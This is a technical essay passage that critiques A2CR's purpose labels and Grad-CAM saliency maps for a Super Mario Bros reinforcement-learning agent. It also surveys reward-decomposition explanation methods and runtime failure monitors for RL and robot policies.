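Averaging may also explain why the Hovering maps are broad. By definition, little changes on the screen in a Hovering step, so large parts of Δs should be close to zero. Away from the edges of the image, a convolutional layer gives the same output wherever its input is the same, so each feature map will have nearly the same value across those parts. If the weighted sum of these values is positive, Grad-CAM colours the whole area evenly. A broad map is reasonable if the Reasoner is using the absence of change as evidence for Hovering, as it may well be. But the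 breadth would then reflect how little changed on the screen, regardless of what the agent was doing or why.

The maps are probably coarse as well. If the Reasoner's three convolutional layers have the sizes common in Atari agents, its last feature maps have 7 × 7 cells, each covering about 12 × 12 pixels of the shrunken frame. A mushroom is only about 5 pixels wide at that scale, so a patch that seems to outline it could just as easily come from the block next to it.

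### Whose reasons are they?

A more basic problem would remain even if Grad-CAM were perfectly faithful to the Reasoner. For label j, the map depends only on the Reasoner's parameters φ and the difference between the states:

map for label j = Grad-CAM(φ, Δs, j)

The Reasoner produces its label and maps without using the policy π, the action a or the critic's value v(s). If one agent jumps because of a mushroom and another because of an enemy below it, but the frames before and after the jump are the same, a given Reasoner produces the same label and the same four maps for both agents.

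The input also mixes the causes of an action with its effects. If Mario touches the mushroom, it disappears and leaves a mushroom-shaped mark in the difference image. That mark may be bright on the saliency map because Mario collected the mushroom, even if the agent jumped to avoid the enemy.

Not all of the input comes from after the action, however. If the three-frame stack that makes up a state moves on by one frame per step, then s = (f₁, f₂, f₃), s′ = (f₂, f₃, f₄), and

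Δs = (f₂ − f₁, f₃ − f₂, f₄ − f₃)

Only the last difference contains the new frame, f₄. The actor had all the information in the other two when it chose to jump. But the Reasoner's first layer combines all three differences, and Grad-CAM produces a single map for the result, so a viewer can't tell whether a bright patch reflects movement before or after the jump.

A2CR's maps can still carry information about an agent's general tendencies that a spectator wouldn't have. The Reasoner learns from games played with the agent's policy, and its labels depend on that agent's critic. If a second agent had learned to value different things, a Reasoner trained on it could produce different labels and maps for the same two frames.

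If the Reasoner is accurate and the map is faithful to it, a bright mushroom on a Breakout map is evidence that, in this agent's games, such changes on the screen tended to accompany large gains, large screen changes or both. The map can't show which, because Breakout is a single output that combines the two. A mushroom sliding along the ground changes pixels, so it might support the label even if it has no connection to the gain.

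Even a real connection to the gain could be indirect. If mushrooms usually appear on stretches where Mario runs fast, the Reasoner could learn to use them as a sign of high gain even if the critic doesn't use them. If the critic does use them, that only shows how it evaluates frames. The Reasoner is linked to the agent through averages over many steps, not through the computation that produced this particular jump.

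### Does the mushroom fit the label?

Guo and colleagues list acquiring equipment under Self-improvement, and a mushroom that makes Mario bigger seems to be equipment, yet the label in their example is Breakout. The "mushroom" may be an enemy, because Mario's most common enemies, the Goombas, look like mushrooms, and defeating an opponent counts as Breakout. Guo and colleagues don't specify whether it is an enemy or an item. If it is a Goomba, a reader could naturally interpret the map as "to collect the item" and be wrong about both the purpose and the object.

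If it is the item, the formula can still produce Breakout, because running right tends to raise both the gain and the screen change, whether or not a mushroom is nearby.

The game's reward makes a direct link to the mushroom unlikely, because it counts only movement to the right, the clock and death. According to Christian Kauten's documentation on PyPI, the environment limits each step's reward to between −15 and 15. After each step, the environment also reports Mario's size, coins and score in a separate record that doesn't affect the reward. Guo and colleagues list the game version and action set they used but don't mention changing the reward.

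Defeating an enemy therefore earns no direct reward either. A mushroom can still have indirect value, because a bigger Mario survives a hit that would kill a small one. Suppose a mushroom prevents a death n steps later, which avoids a 15-point penalty and lets the agent continue from a state with a value of 20. With γ = 0.9, the mushroom is worth about 0.9ⁿ × 35 when Mario collects it, which is 12.2 if the danger is 10 steps away but only 0.18 if it is 50 steps away. A critic could therefore learn to value a mushroom just before a dangerous spot, but on a quiet stretch the mushroom's effect would be tiny compared with a few points for moving right.

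### Testing the map on the actor

The most direct check is to mask the highlighted region, as with the painted sky earlier, and run the actor again. The mask has to go on s, the actor's input, and cover the highlighted object, such as the mushroom, in all three stacked frames, since it may have moved between them. A highlighted object that came into view only after the action isn't in s, so it can't have influenced the choice.

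If π̃ is the policy's output for the masked state, the total change is

D = ½ Σₐ |π(a|s) − π̃(a|s)|

If the probability of a jump falls from 0.7 to 0.2 and none of the other eleven actions becomes less likely, D is 0.5. This number alone means little, because the actor might react to any unfamiliar patch. One would therefore also mask randomly chosen regions of the same size elsewhere in the frame, and the regions that Grad-CAM highlights when applied to the actor. If random masks typically give a D of 0.05, the mushroom clearly matters to the policy, but if they give 0.4, the test has mostly measured how sensitive the actor is to altered frames. Blurring regions, as Greydanus and colleagues do, would alter the frame less than painting over them. The test should use many frames drawn at random, since a few chosen examples could favour either conclusion.

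The same mask can show where an explanation fails. Removing the mushroom from both states and running the Reasoner again would test whether its label depends on the mushroom. Recalculating v(s′) − v(s) from the altered states would test whether the critic's gain does. If the label is no longer Breakout but the gain and the jump probability stay the same, the map describes the Reasoner correctly but not the agent. If all three change, this is much better evidence that the mushroom contributed to both the evaluation and the choice.

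A different experiment could test whether the maps reflect what an agent learned to value. Farama Foundation's *MO-Supermario*, a variant of the game environment, has separate rewards for collecting coins and killing enemies. One could train one agent for distance alone and another with a large reward for coins, give each its own Reasoner, and show both Reasoners the same pairs of frames in which Mario collects a coin. If the coin is bright only on the second agent's Breakout and Self-improvement maps, the maps carry some information about the agent's reward. If it is equally bright on both agents' maps, it is more likely bright because a disappearing coin is a conspicuous change on the screen.

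## What do the labels reveal about an agent's exploration, failures and training?

Guo and colleagues also claim that, taken together, the proportions of the four purpose labels show how strongly an algorithm encourages exploration, that rapid changes of label can be a sign of a coming failure, and that training is complete when the proportions settle down. These claims could be true even if individual labels don't give the agent's reasons, because the labels only have to track something useful about its behaviour.

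### A noisier player

Exploration means trying actions whose results the agent doesn't yet know well. To vary it, Guo and colleagues made their trained agents' choices more random. They had one agent for the first level of each of the game's eight worlds. At every step, they added 0.001 to each of the 12 action probabilities between 0 and 19 times, then rescaled the results to sum to 1. Each agent played 100 episodes, or attempts at the level, at each of the 20 settings, for a total of 16,000 episodes.

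The table gives the average share of each label without any additions and with 19.

| World | Breakout | Self-improvement | Hovering | Prospect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 → 0.56 | 0.09 → 0.13 | 0.04 → 0.23 | 0.06 → 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.74 → 0.56 | 0.10 → 0.17 | 0.10 → 0.19 | 0.06 → 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.35 → 0.22 | 0.22 → 0.21 | 0.28 → 0.45 | 0.15 → 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.56 → 0.35 | 0.20 → 0.22 | 0.07 → 0.28 | 0.17 → 0.14 |
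| 5 | 0.47 → 0.28 | 0.20 → 0.23 | 0.15 → 0.35 | 0.18 → 0.15 |
| 6 | 0.49 → 0.27 | 0.36 → 0.36 | 0.09 → 0.29 | 0.06 → 0.08 |
| 7 | 0.62 → 0.30 | 0.10 → 0.20 | 0.12 → 0.37 | 0.16 → 0.13 |
| 8 | 0.57 → 0.30 | 0.18 → 0.27 | 0.09 → 0.33 | 0.16 → 0.10 |

Breakout's share fell and Hovering's rose in all eight worlds, by too much for chance to explain. In World 1, the standard deviation of the Breakout share between episodes was 0.06 at first and 0.15 with 19 additions, so the standard errors of the two averages are only about 0.006 and 0.015. Smaller differences are less reliable, such as the rise in World 1's Breakout share from 0.64 to 0.69 between 10 and 11 additions.

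What the additions do to the agent is easy to work out. After k of them, the probability of an action is

π′(a|s) = (π(a|s) + 0.001k) / (1 + 0.012k)

which is the same as

π′(a|s) = (1 − ε)π(a|s) + ε/12, where ε = 0.012k / (1 + 0.012k)

For k = 19, ε is 0.228/1.228, or about 0.19. The agent therefore behaves as if it ignored its policy in 19 per cent of its steps and pressed one of the 12 button combinations at random. (If the rescaling happened after every single addition, the figure would be 20 per cent.)

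Random button presses slow progress in Super Mario Bros. The source code of plangym, a software library for game environments, lists four button combinations that include right and four that include left, so a random choice sends Mario backward as often as forward. A step to the left loses reward and, because the screen never scrolls back, changes little in the picture. Steps with low gain and little change are labelled Hovering. An agent that pressed random buttons a fifth of the time would therefore get fewer Breakout labels and more Hovering labels, even if its purposes had not changed.

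The share of Breakout labels fell by more than the random steps alone could cause. If none of those steps counted as Breakout and all the others were unaffected, World 1's share would drop from 0.81 to 0.81 × 0.81, or about 0.66, but it dropped to 0.56. The shares for the other seven worlds also fell further than this calculation predicts. This is plausibly because one stray press spoils several steps, since Mario may lose speed or run into a pipe and need time to recover. The Reasoner's input also covers several frames, so a single stumble can affect more than one label.

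The names of the labels fit the exploration claim poorly. Guo and colleagues found no clear trend in Prospect, the label for dangerous exploration, which rose slightly in three worlds and fell in five. Only Hovering rose in every world. They describe it as mostly mundane or conservative behaviour, though they also include repeated exploration of familiar states.

A control experiment could separate the effect of exploration from that of clumsy play by replacing 19 per cent of the agent's actions with doing nothing, which slows Mario down without making him try anything new. If Breakout falls and Hovering rises by similar amounts, the label proportions measure progress through the level rather than exploration.

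### Can the proportions measure exploration?

Guo and colleagues suggest using the proportions to estimate how much an algorithm encourages exploration, and then choosing a suitable algorithm for each environment. But they changed the behaviour of agents that had already finished training, so the agents learned nothing from their random actions. Testing the suggestion would require training agents with different exploration settings, such as different entropy weights, and checking whether their label proportions differ.

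The proportions also can't be used to rank exploration by agents from different worlds. World 3's agent had a Breakout share of 0.35 with no added random actions, while World 1's agent still had 0.56 when a fifth of its actions were random. Both had trained with the same entropy weight. The shares would suggest that World 3's agent had been encouraged to explore more, but only World 1's agent had added randomness. The shares have no common scale because the levels have different layouts and enemies, and each agent has its own critic and Reasoner.

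Labels aren't needed just to measure how random a policy is, because the actor outputs the action probabilities. Nineteen additions raise the entropy of the policy from the mushroom frame, which puts 0.7 on jump, from 1.33 to 1.67. They would raise the entropy of a policy that always picked the same action from 0 to 0.86. Guo and colleagues use the number of additions as their measure and don't give the entropies, even though the same number of additions can raise entropy by quite different amounts.

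Acting randomly is different from exploring the game. In simple grid worlds, *Marginalized State Distribution Entropy Regularization in Policy Optimization* (2019) compared agents given a bonus for varied actions with agents given one for visiting varied states, and the second group covered more of the grid. The same is plausible for Mario, because random presses of left and right largely cancel out and keep him near the start.

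A more direct approach is to record where the agent goes. *SUN* (2026) does this with coverage, which counts the states the agent visited at least once, and entropy, which here measures how evenly it spread its visits. Both are needed because every method reached perfect coverage in the grid worlds tested, but some still concentrated their visits in small regions. For Mario, one could divide the level into small squares and count his visits to each. If noisier agents die sooner, they may well cover less of the level, and a rising Hovering share would then accompany less exploration.

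### Gain and screen change are not independent

The shares also allow a rough check of the assumption, made in the convergence theorem's corollary, that the gain and the screen change are independent. In World 1, without additions, the gain was large in 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90 of the steps and the screen change was large in 0.81 + 0.06 = 0.87. If the two were independent, multiplying these shares would give the proportion of each label.

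| Label | Share in World 1 | Share if independent |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 0.81 | 0.90 × 0.87 = 0.78 |
| Self-improvement | 0.09 | 0.90 × 0.13 = 0.12 |
| Hovering | 0.04 | 0.10 × 0.13 = 0.01 |
| Prospect | 0.06 | 0.10 × 0.87 = 0.09 |

Breakout is only slightly more common than expected under independence, but Hovering is about three times as common as expected. The correlation between "large gain" and "large change" is about 0.27. The correlation is positive in all eight worlds, ranging from 0.03 in World 4, where independence nearly holds, to 0.46 in World 2.

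Moving right is the obvious common cause, since it both earns reward and scrolls the screen. More fumbling should strengthen the correlation by mixing more steps in which Mario is stuck with the steps in which he runs. This happens in World 1, where the correlation is about 0.5 with 19 additions.

However, these shares come from the Reasoner's predictions, while the corollary is about the formula's own labels. The Reasoner's only input is the change between frames, so it may have learned to predict a large gain whenever the screen scrolls, which would exaggerate the correlation.

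The shares are also averages over episodes. Even if gain and change were independent within every episode, the averages would show too much Breakout and Hovering if Mario got stuck early in some episodes and ran freely in others. World 2 may be such a case. Its Hovering share averages 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.18, which suggests that most episodes had very little Hovering and a few had a great deal. A proper test would use the values of G and S_e for individual steps.

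The proportions could still converge even if gain and screen change aren't independent, as long as the two settle into a stable joint pattern. But if both halves of a label depend largely on whether Mario is running right, the four labels contain less information than their names imply.

### Do changing labels warn of failure?

Guo and colleagues show a final failed episode in which the label changes rapidly. They interpret large short-term fluctuations as a sign that the agent's purpose or behaviour is becoming unstable, which may end in failure. They present this as a way to detect dangerous behaviour early.

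An episode chosen because it ended in death can't show how often labels fluctuate when nothing bad follows. Labels change often in ordinary play too, and how often depends on the level. Suppose for simplicity that each label were an independent draw from the shares in the first table. Two successive labels would then differ with probability

1 − (0.81² + 0.09² + 0.04² + 0.06²) = 0.33

in World 1, but 0.73 in World 3. Real labels depend on their neighbours, so the true rates are probably lower. Still, the agent in World 3 learned to pass its level, and an alarm tuned to World 1 might sound there almost all the time.

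Labels can also change for reasons other than an unstable purpose. If a step's gain is close to the average, a tiny difference can switch its label from Breakout to Prospect. A stretch with many gaps and enemies requires Mario to run, stop and jump in quick succession, so the labels may vary because the level is difficult, even if the agent is handling it well. Such variation could still be a useful warning of danger, but it would be weak evidence that the agent's purpose is unstable.

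Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024) built and tested a similar alarm in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, for robots whose policies plan a short sequence of actions, carry out the first few and then plan again. Successive plans overlap in time, so they can conflict. A robot that first plans to pass an obstacle on the left and then on the right is behaving erratically. The monitor measures how much each plan differs from the previous one, adds up the differences over the run, and sounds an alarm when the total exceeds a threshold γ (unrelated to the discount factor). The researchers set γ so that only a small fraction δ of earlier successful runs exceed it. If new successful runs resemble those, the probability of a false alarm is at most δ.

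Even this monitor misses failures in which a robot confidently puts an object in the wrong place, or stalls and repeats the same output. Agia and colleagues therefore added a second detector, a vision-language model that watches the video and judges whether the robot is making progress. Together, the two detected 18 per cent more failures than either alone. Mario can fail in similar ways. If he runs straight into a pit, the labels may be Breakout until the last step, and if he pushes against a pipe until the clock runs out, they may be Hovering throughout. An alarm based on changes of label would miss both failures.

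Such a consistency score can also raise false alarms. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, point out that it typically rises when a robot is merely choosing between two good options. Their own system sounds an alarm only if the robot's observations have been unfamiliar and its actions uncertain for some time.

In *SMARLA*, Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2023) tested a warning system for reinforcement-learning agents. They trained a classifier on the agents' Q-values to estimate, at each step, the probability that the episode would end in a safety violation, such as a collision. The alarm sounded when the upper end of a 95 per cent confidence interval around this estimate passed 50 per cent. They ran 1,000 new episodes of each of three tasks: driving an underpowered car up a hill, balancing a pole on a cart, and driving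 on a highway.

| Task | Violations predicted | False alarms | Average steps left after the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car on a hill | 132 of 132 | 2 | 74 |
| Pole on a cart | 99 of 99 | 11 | 104 |
| Highway | 40 of 59 | 46 | 3 |

On the highway, more than half of the alarms were false, although Zolfagharian and colleagues report a false-positive rate of only 4.8 per cent. Both figures can be true because safe episodes were much more common than unsafe ones. In the pole task, making the alarm stricter by using the lower end of the interval eliminated the false alarms but cut the average warning time from 104 steps to 83.

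A long warning time means little by itself. As *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) notes, a detector that immediately sounds an alarm in every run detects failures as early as possible but is useless. It catches every failure but also flags every successful run, so its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on failed runs and its accuracy on successful runs, is 50 per cent.

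Guo and colleagues could run such a test on their 16,000 episodes. They might count label changes over the last 20 steps, set a threshold that only 5 per cent of one group of successful episodes ever exceed, and then measure missed deaths, false alarms and warning time on other episodes. The alarm would also have to do better than simpler ones. An obvious one would sound when the critic's value drops sharply, since death carries a penalty of 15 points. In World 8, where the agent consistently fails just before the end of the level, an alarm that sounded whenever Mario got that far would predict those deaths without using any labels.

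### Stable proportions and finished training

Guo and colleagues recorded the proportion of each of the formula's labels during training. Breakout and Self-improvement rose and then levelled off, Prospect fell to a stable share, and Hovering fluctuated a little before settling. They take this convergence as a sign that training is complete.

The proportions settled in Worlds 1, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, where the agents learned to pass the levels. In World 2, the agent failed and the proportions kept fluctuating, so Guo and colleagues conclude that it needed more training. Stable proportions don't imply success, however, because the agent in World 8 also failed even though its proportions settled. Guo and colleagues consider its training complete and believe that it was trapped in a local optimum, a policy that small changes can't improve although much better ones exist.

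No particular mix of labels separates the agents that passed their level from those that failed. World 2's failed agent had a Breakout share of 0.74, the second highest of the eight, while World 3's agent passed with the lowest. The game score isn't a reliable guide across levels either. World 8's agent failed, but it averaged 2,284 points over its last 100 training episodes, more than the agents that passed in Worlds 3, 5 and 7. A record of how often each agent reaches the end of its level would show more simply which ones succeed.

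The proportions are a more promising sign that learning has stopped, but they can mislead in both directions. The formula compares each gain with the recent average, so it can't detect an improvement that multiplies all gains by the same factor. If three steps have gains of 1, 2 and 6, the average is 3 and one step counts as large. If the agent improves until the gains are 2, 4 and 12, the average is 6 and one step still counts as large, so the proportions stay the same even though the agent has become twice as good.

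The label proportions can also fluctuate after learning has stopped. The pool holds only 1,000 steps, so a single episode in which Mario gets stuck could shift the proportions considerably. This may have happened in World 2. When Guo and colleagues later tested that agent with its policy fixed, its Hovering share had a standard deviation of 0.18 between episodes, compared with 0.04 to 0.08 in the other worlds. Freezing the policy in the middle of training while the pool continues to fill would test this explanation. If the proportions fluctuate as much as before, the cause is differences between episodes, and more training might not help.

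The evidence for the stopping rule also comes from only one agent per world, and the proportions failed to settle in only one case. Guo and colleagues give no numerical criterion for "settled" and don't compare the labels with the reward curve, which researchers already use to judge when training has levelled off. They recommend longer training for World 2 and different settings for World 8, but don't report whether either worked.

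## What changes when purposes are built into the agent's reward?

A2CR adds its labels to an agent that learned from a single reward number. In reward decomposition, someone splits the reward into named types, such as progress or survival, before training. The agent learns a separate value for each type, so the types are part of its own predictions.

If R_c is the reward of type c, the total reward is

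R(s,a) = Σ_c R_c(s,a)

The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, so the agent's estimate splits in the same way:

Q(s,a) = Σ_c Q_c(s,a)

Q_c(s,a) is the agent's estimate of the discounted future reward of type c if it takes action a in state s. The agent picks the action with the largest total across reward types, as any value-based agent does when it isn't exploring.

### Reading the trade-off from the bars

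Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, explain why an agent prefers action a₁ to action a₂ by subtracting their values type by type:

Δ_c = Q_c(s,a₁) − Q_c(s,a₂)

They draw the differences as a bar chart. Suppose that someone adds a reward for items to Mario's rewards for progress and his penalty for death, and that Mario stands near the mushroom while an enemy walks towards him. The values might be:

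| Reward type | Jump | Run right | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress | 5.0 | 7.0 | −2.0 |
| Death | −0.5 | −3.5 | +3.0 |
| Items | 0.2 | 0.0 | +0.2 |
| Total | 4.7 | 3.5 | +1.2 |

The agent jumps because the lower risk of death outweighs the lost progress. Without the item bar, jumping would still score 1.0 higher, so "to collect the item" would be the wrong label for this choice.

Readers can be overwhelmed by a chart with many bars, so Juozapaitis and colleagues also define a minimal sufficient explanation. They first add up the chosen action's disadvantages, which total 2.0 here. The positive half of the explanation is the smallest set of advantages whose sum exceeds that total. Here, death is enough on its own, with an advantage of 3.0. The negative half shows why the positive half can't be any smaller. To find it, they drop the smallest advantage from the positive half, add up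 what remains, and take the smallest set of disadvantages whose sum exceeds the result. In this example nothing remains, so the sum is zero and progress makes up the negative half. The whole explanation is that a lower risk of death outweighs lost progress.

If the advantage for death were only 1.9, it would no longer be enough by itself, so the explanation would also have to include items (1.9 + 0.2 = 2.1), even though the mushroom would still be worth only 0.2.

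Juozapaitis and colleagues applied the method to Lunar Lander, a game in which the agent lands a spacecraft. The reward included a penalty for crashing, a bonus for landing, fuel costs and several shaping rewards, which are extra rewards that guide an agent towards its goal during training. Near the landing pad, the minimal explanation for firing the main engine consisted mainly of the shaping rewards for speed and distance to the pad, although the researchers had expected the crash penalty to matter most. They found the same pattern at other decision points. The label "to avoid a crash" would have seemed natural, but it would have left out the shaping rewards that made up most of the explanation.

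### When the parts don't describe the whole agent

The bars are only informative about the future if each Q_c predicts what the whole agent will go on to do. After a step to state s′, the algorithm that Juozapaitis and colleagues recommend finds the action a⁺ with the largest total value in s′, then adjusts every component towards

r_c + γQ_c(s′,a⁺)

They prove that when the values are stored in a table, the components converge to the correct values for the best policy. An earlier method, Hybrid Reward Architecture (HRA), instead adjusts each component towards r_c + γ max Q_c(s′,a′), as if the agent would pursue only that type of reward from then on.

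In a small grid world with cliffs, gold and treasure, this led the HRA agent to push against a wall directly below the treasure until the episode ended. Its treasure values were similar for all four actions, but its gold values were higher for the three that didn't end the episode. An agent pursuing only gold could still have walked to the gold among the cliffs. The HRA agent never did, because in the next state the same sum of values led it to push against the wall again.

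HRA's bars were faithful to the agent's choice, since the agent used their sum to select the action, but they were inaccurate predictions of the rewards that would follow. They can still help a researcher find the fault.

### A map for each reward type

Each Q_c is the output of a network, so any of the usual saliency methods can trace it back to the frame. With a perturbation map, one blurs a region to get an altered state s̃ and records the change for one action:

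M_c = Q_c(s,a) − Q_c(s̃,a)

Summed over all the types, these changes equal the change in Q(s,a), which the agent compares across actions. Gradients add up in the same way, because the derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives. A2CR's four label scores, by contrast, don't add up to anything the actor uses.

The saliency maps for the separate reward components add up to the map for the total value only if they keep their signs. Suppose that blurring a cloud lowers the progress value of jumping by 0.5 and raises its death value by 0.5. The total value doesn't change, but maps of squares or absolute values show a bright cloud for both progress and death. Grad-CAM has a similar problem. If the components share their convolutional layers, their weighted feature maps add up correctly until the last step, when Grad-CAM discards the negative values from each map separately.

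A saliency map of the difference Δ_c shows what matters to the choice between two actions, because any effect that both actions share cancels out. In the example, if blurring the enemy reduces the death difference from 3.0 to 0 and changes nothing else, the total difference becomes −1.8 and the agent runs. If blurring the mushroom removes only the item difference, the total is 1.0 and the agent still jumps. On a common colour scale, the enemy would be bright on the death map and the mushroom faint on the item map.

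The link is weaker for agents like the one in A2CR. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* extends the idea to a broad class of actor-critic algorithms, but in these the components divide the critic's estimate, and a separate actor picks the action.

### Oxygen and sharks

In these examples, people chose the reward types. In *Distributional Reward Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2019) had the agent learn them instead. They gave it only the total reward and the number of channels to split it into, and it learned a probability distribution of future reward for each channel. Combining these distributions gives the distribution of total future reward.

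The total reward alone doesn't determine the split between the two channels, since one could predict all of it or each could predict half. Lin and colleagues therefore added a training term that compares the two channels' best actions and favours splits in which those actions lead to different predictions of total reward.

They illustrate the result with two channels in Seaquest, a game in which a submarine scores by shooting sharks and rescuing divers and has to surface for oxygen. For the action the whole agent would choose, they drew a Jacobian map of each channel's value. They interpret one map as focusing on oxygen and the other on sharks and where sharks tend to appear.

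Lin and colleagues named the channels after training, and their names aren't consistent. The paper describes the first channel as refilling oxygen, rescuing divers and surviving, which are different purposes. By its account of the game, points come from sharks and divers, so oxygen would matter because a submarine without it can't score later.

The channels' actions, as well as the maps, are evidence of what they learned. In one recorded game, the first channel's best action was more often to go up, and the second's to go down and fire. When Lin and colleagues let each channel steer the submarine by itself, the first stayed near the surface, while the second hunted sharks and soon died from lack of oxygen. This test shows more clearly than any map that the channels learned different things. But a channel that valued being near the surface would probably have behaved like the first one, whatever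 it had learned about oxygen or divers.

One could test the name "oxygen" by editing the frame so that the oxygen display is almost empty, leaving the submarine deep and everything else unchanged. If the first channel's value for going up then rises relative to its values for other actions, and the second channel's doesn't, the name has some support. Adding and removing divers would test the rival name. One could also compare each channel's rewards with the game's record of shots and rescues, and train several agents to see whether the same two channels emerge each time.

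People also choose the number of channels. Lin and colleagues found that three channels worked better than two in Seaquest, and someone would have to name the third. The names may also stop being correct during training. *RD2* (Lin, Yang and colleagues), a later paper by much the same group, notes that most methods for discovering reward types depend on the agent's policy, which changes as the agent learns.

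In the 2023 A2CR paper, Guo and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, they were the first to provide saliency maps based on an action's purpose. If a purpose is a type of reward, Lin and colleagues had done this four years earlier. So had Anderson and colleagues in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), where they drew a map for each reward type in a study with 124 participants. The claim may still hold for purposes that aren't types of reward, such as the categories used for Breakout.

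### A map that landed on the scoreboard

In the game Gopher, a farmer protects carrots from a gopher that tunnels up to eat them. *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) splits the reward into 0.8 for hitting the gopher and 0.15 for filling a hole. It applies Grad-CAM to each component for a frame in which the agent has just filled a hole. The saliency map for the hole-filling component highlights the scoreboard.

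Lu and colleagues consider this a causal fallacy because the score changes as a result of the reward. That is true of the game, but the scoreboard may still influence the agent. Song and colleagues showed with Sonic that agents can come to rely on a score display during training. If this agent's network relied on the score, the map was faithful and the flaw was in what the agent had learned. If it didn't, Grad-CAM may have coloured an area that the network ignored. Covering the score and recalculating Q_c would help distinguish these two cases.

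Lu and colleagues also trained a version of the agent with additional outputs that predict the immediate reward of each type. The maps for these outputs highlighted more relevant areas, the ground at the far left and the farmer's body, though not precisely. They suggest that Q-values blur cause and effect because they compress a long future into one number. The agent's performance fell by 7.62 per cent, which they regard as moderate. But this agent still chooses actions by their Q-values, so the more sensible maps are for outputs that aren't used to choose actions.

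Their main proposal is to learn which parts of the state matter to each component while the agent trains. For component i, a small network produces a mask mⁱ(s), which multiplies the features ψ(s) that the convolutional layers extract:

αⁱ = mⁱ(s) × ψ(s)

Training has four aims. The features should stay the same when the scoreboard changes, and the rewards predicted from the masked features should add up to the actual reward. Each mask should also let through as little as possible, and masks for different reward components should share little information. To alter the scoreboard, Lu and colleagues take the frame's Fourier transform and blend its amplitudes with those of a frame without a score, leaving the phases unchanged.

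Lu and colleagues decide from their own knowledge of the game that the scoreboard is irrelevant, and they train the features not to depend on it. A mask that leaves out the scoreboard is therefore no evidence about whether the original agent used it.

There are two versions, and which one an agent uses matters when explaining its actions. In Q-Mask, each Q_c receives only its masked features, so the agent can't base its choice on anything the masks remove. In R-Mask, only the reward predictor receives the masked features. Its predicted rewards help train the Q-values, but the Q-values still depend on the full state, so the masks don't limit what the agent uses when it acts.

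Lu and colleagues found that R-Mask's masks were more distinct than Q-Mask's in Gopher and included fewer irrelevant objects. They suspect that Q-Mask had learned to associate rewards with changes in the displayed score. R-Mask's masks thus looked better, even though they are less closely connected to the agent's choice.

Fidelity here is the share of states in which the masked features lead to the same action as the full state. Sparsity is roughly the share of the information that the masks let through, so a lower value means sparser masks. The "Lite" version leaves out the training terms for sparse and separate masks.

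| Game and method | Fidelity | Sparsity |
|---|---|---|
| Gopher, R-Mask | 84.6% | 0.106 |
| Gopher, R-Mask Lite | 79.9% | 0.488 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, R-Mask | 65.8% | 0.435 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, R-Mask Lite | 88.2% | 0.932 |

The Gopher result is good because R-Mask kept much less information and still matched the full-state action more often. In Ms. Pac-Man, it led to a different action in about a third of the states. The Lite version did better there, but it kept almost all the information, and as Lu and colleagues point out, a mask that removes nothing would match the full-state action 100 per cent of the time.

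The third measure, orthogonality, is hard to use. Higher values count as better in the results table but as worse in the discussion. The formula adds the sizes of two masks and subtracts their overlap, which gives the total area they cover, not how separate they are. Two of the eight reported values are also negative, which is impossible for an area.

Lu and colleagues compared the masks with known correct ones in a toy game. On a 4 × 4 grid, the agent gains 2 for reaching a treasure and loses 2 for landing on a monster. Its input is a list of coordinates, so a correct mask for the monster component keeps the positions of the agent and the monster and removes the treasure's. The average deviation from the ideal masks was 0.51 for Q-Mask and 1.91 for R-Mask, and Lu and colleagues count anything below 1 as effective. Q-Mask was more accurate here even though its pictures were less convincing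 in Gopher, which is a good reason not to judge masks by eye. The order could be different in Atari games, however, because the grid is much simpler.

*SLAC* (2025) uses a related restriction for robots, but limits the action instead of the image. Each value component receives only the parts of the action that can affect its reward. For example, the component for a navigation reward receives only the part that moves the robot's base. This prevents the component from learning spurious links between its reward and the other parts of the action.

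Lu and colleagues also combine masks with bars. In one Gopher frame, the agent preferred moving left to moving left while striking. The gopher component was 0.882 for moving left and 0.486 for moving left while striking, and the hole-filling component was 0.683 and 0.730. The differences are 0.396 and −0.047, so the gopher reward accounts for the preference. Lu and colleagues also infer that the agent was getting into position to earn both rewards at the same time. The next state did bring a reward of 0.95, but such a plan depends on when the rewards will arrive, and each Q_c doesn't show this because it sums all future rewards.

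### Splitting the reward by time

*Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2024) splits the value by time instead of type. Its network predicts each of the next N rewards separately, plus one number for all later rewards, and these predictions again sum to Q(s,a).

In their example, a drone can fly up to a treasure worth 4 points or down past four coins worth 1 point each. With a discount factor of 0.95, the two routes have similar values, 3.26 and 3.52, but the parts are very different:

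| Route | Now | +1 step | +2 | +3 | +4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.26 | 3.26 |
| Down | 0 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 3.52 |

The undiscounted rewards are equal, so the drone goes down only because it reaches the coins sooner. Bars for "coins" and "treasure" would show which reward each route leads to, but not that the drone chooses between them based on timing.

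Towers and colleagues applied Grad-CAM to the individual reward predictions of an agent playing Breakout, a game in which a ball knocks bricks out of a wall. The map for the reward one step ahead was bright around the ball. In the map for the reward 40 steps ahead, the bricks were more important than the ball. This fits the game well, but the paper shows maps for only one frame. According to *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), researchers usually make such maps for one agent and a few situations, then interpret them by eye.

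The maps also explain a predicted reward rather than why the agent chose an action. The bricks might affect the reward 40 steps ahead equally whether the paddle moves left or right. Towers and colleagues compare actions separately, by subtracting one action's predicted rewards from another's. In one Seaquest frame, firing was predicted to bring a reward slightly earlier than waiting, after which the predictions for the two actions converged. A map of that early difference would be closer to a reason for firing.

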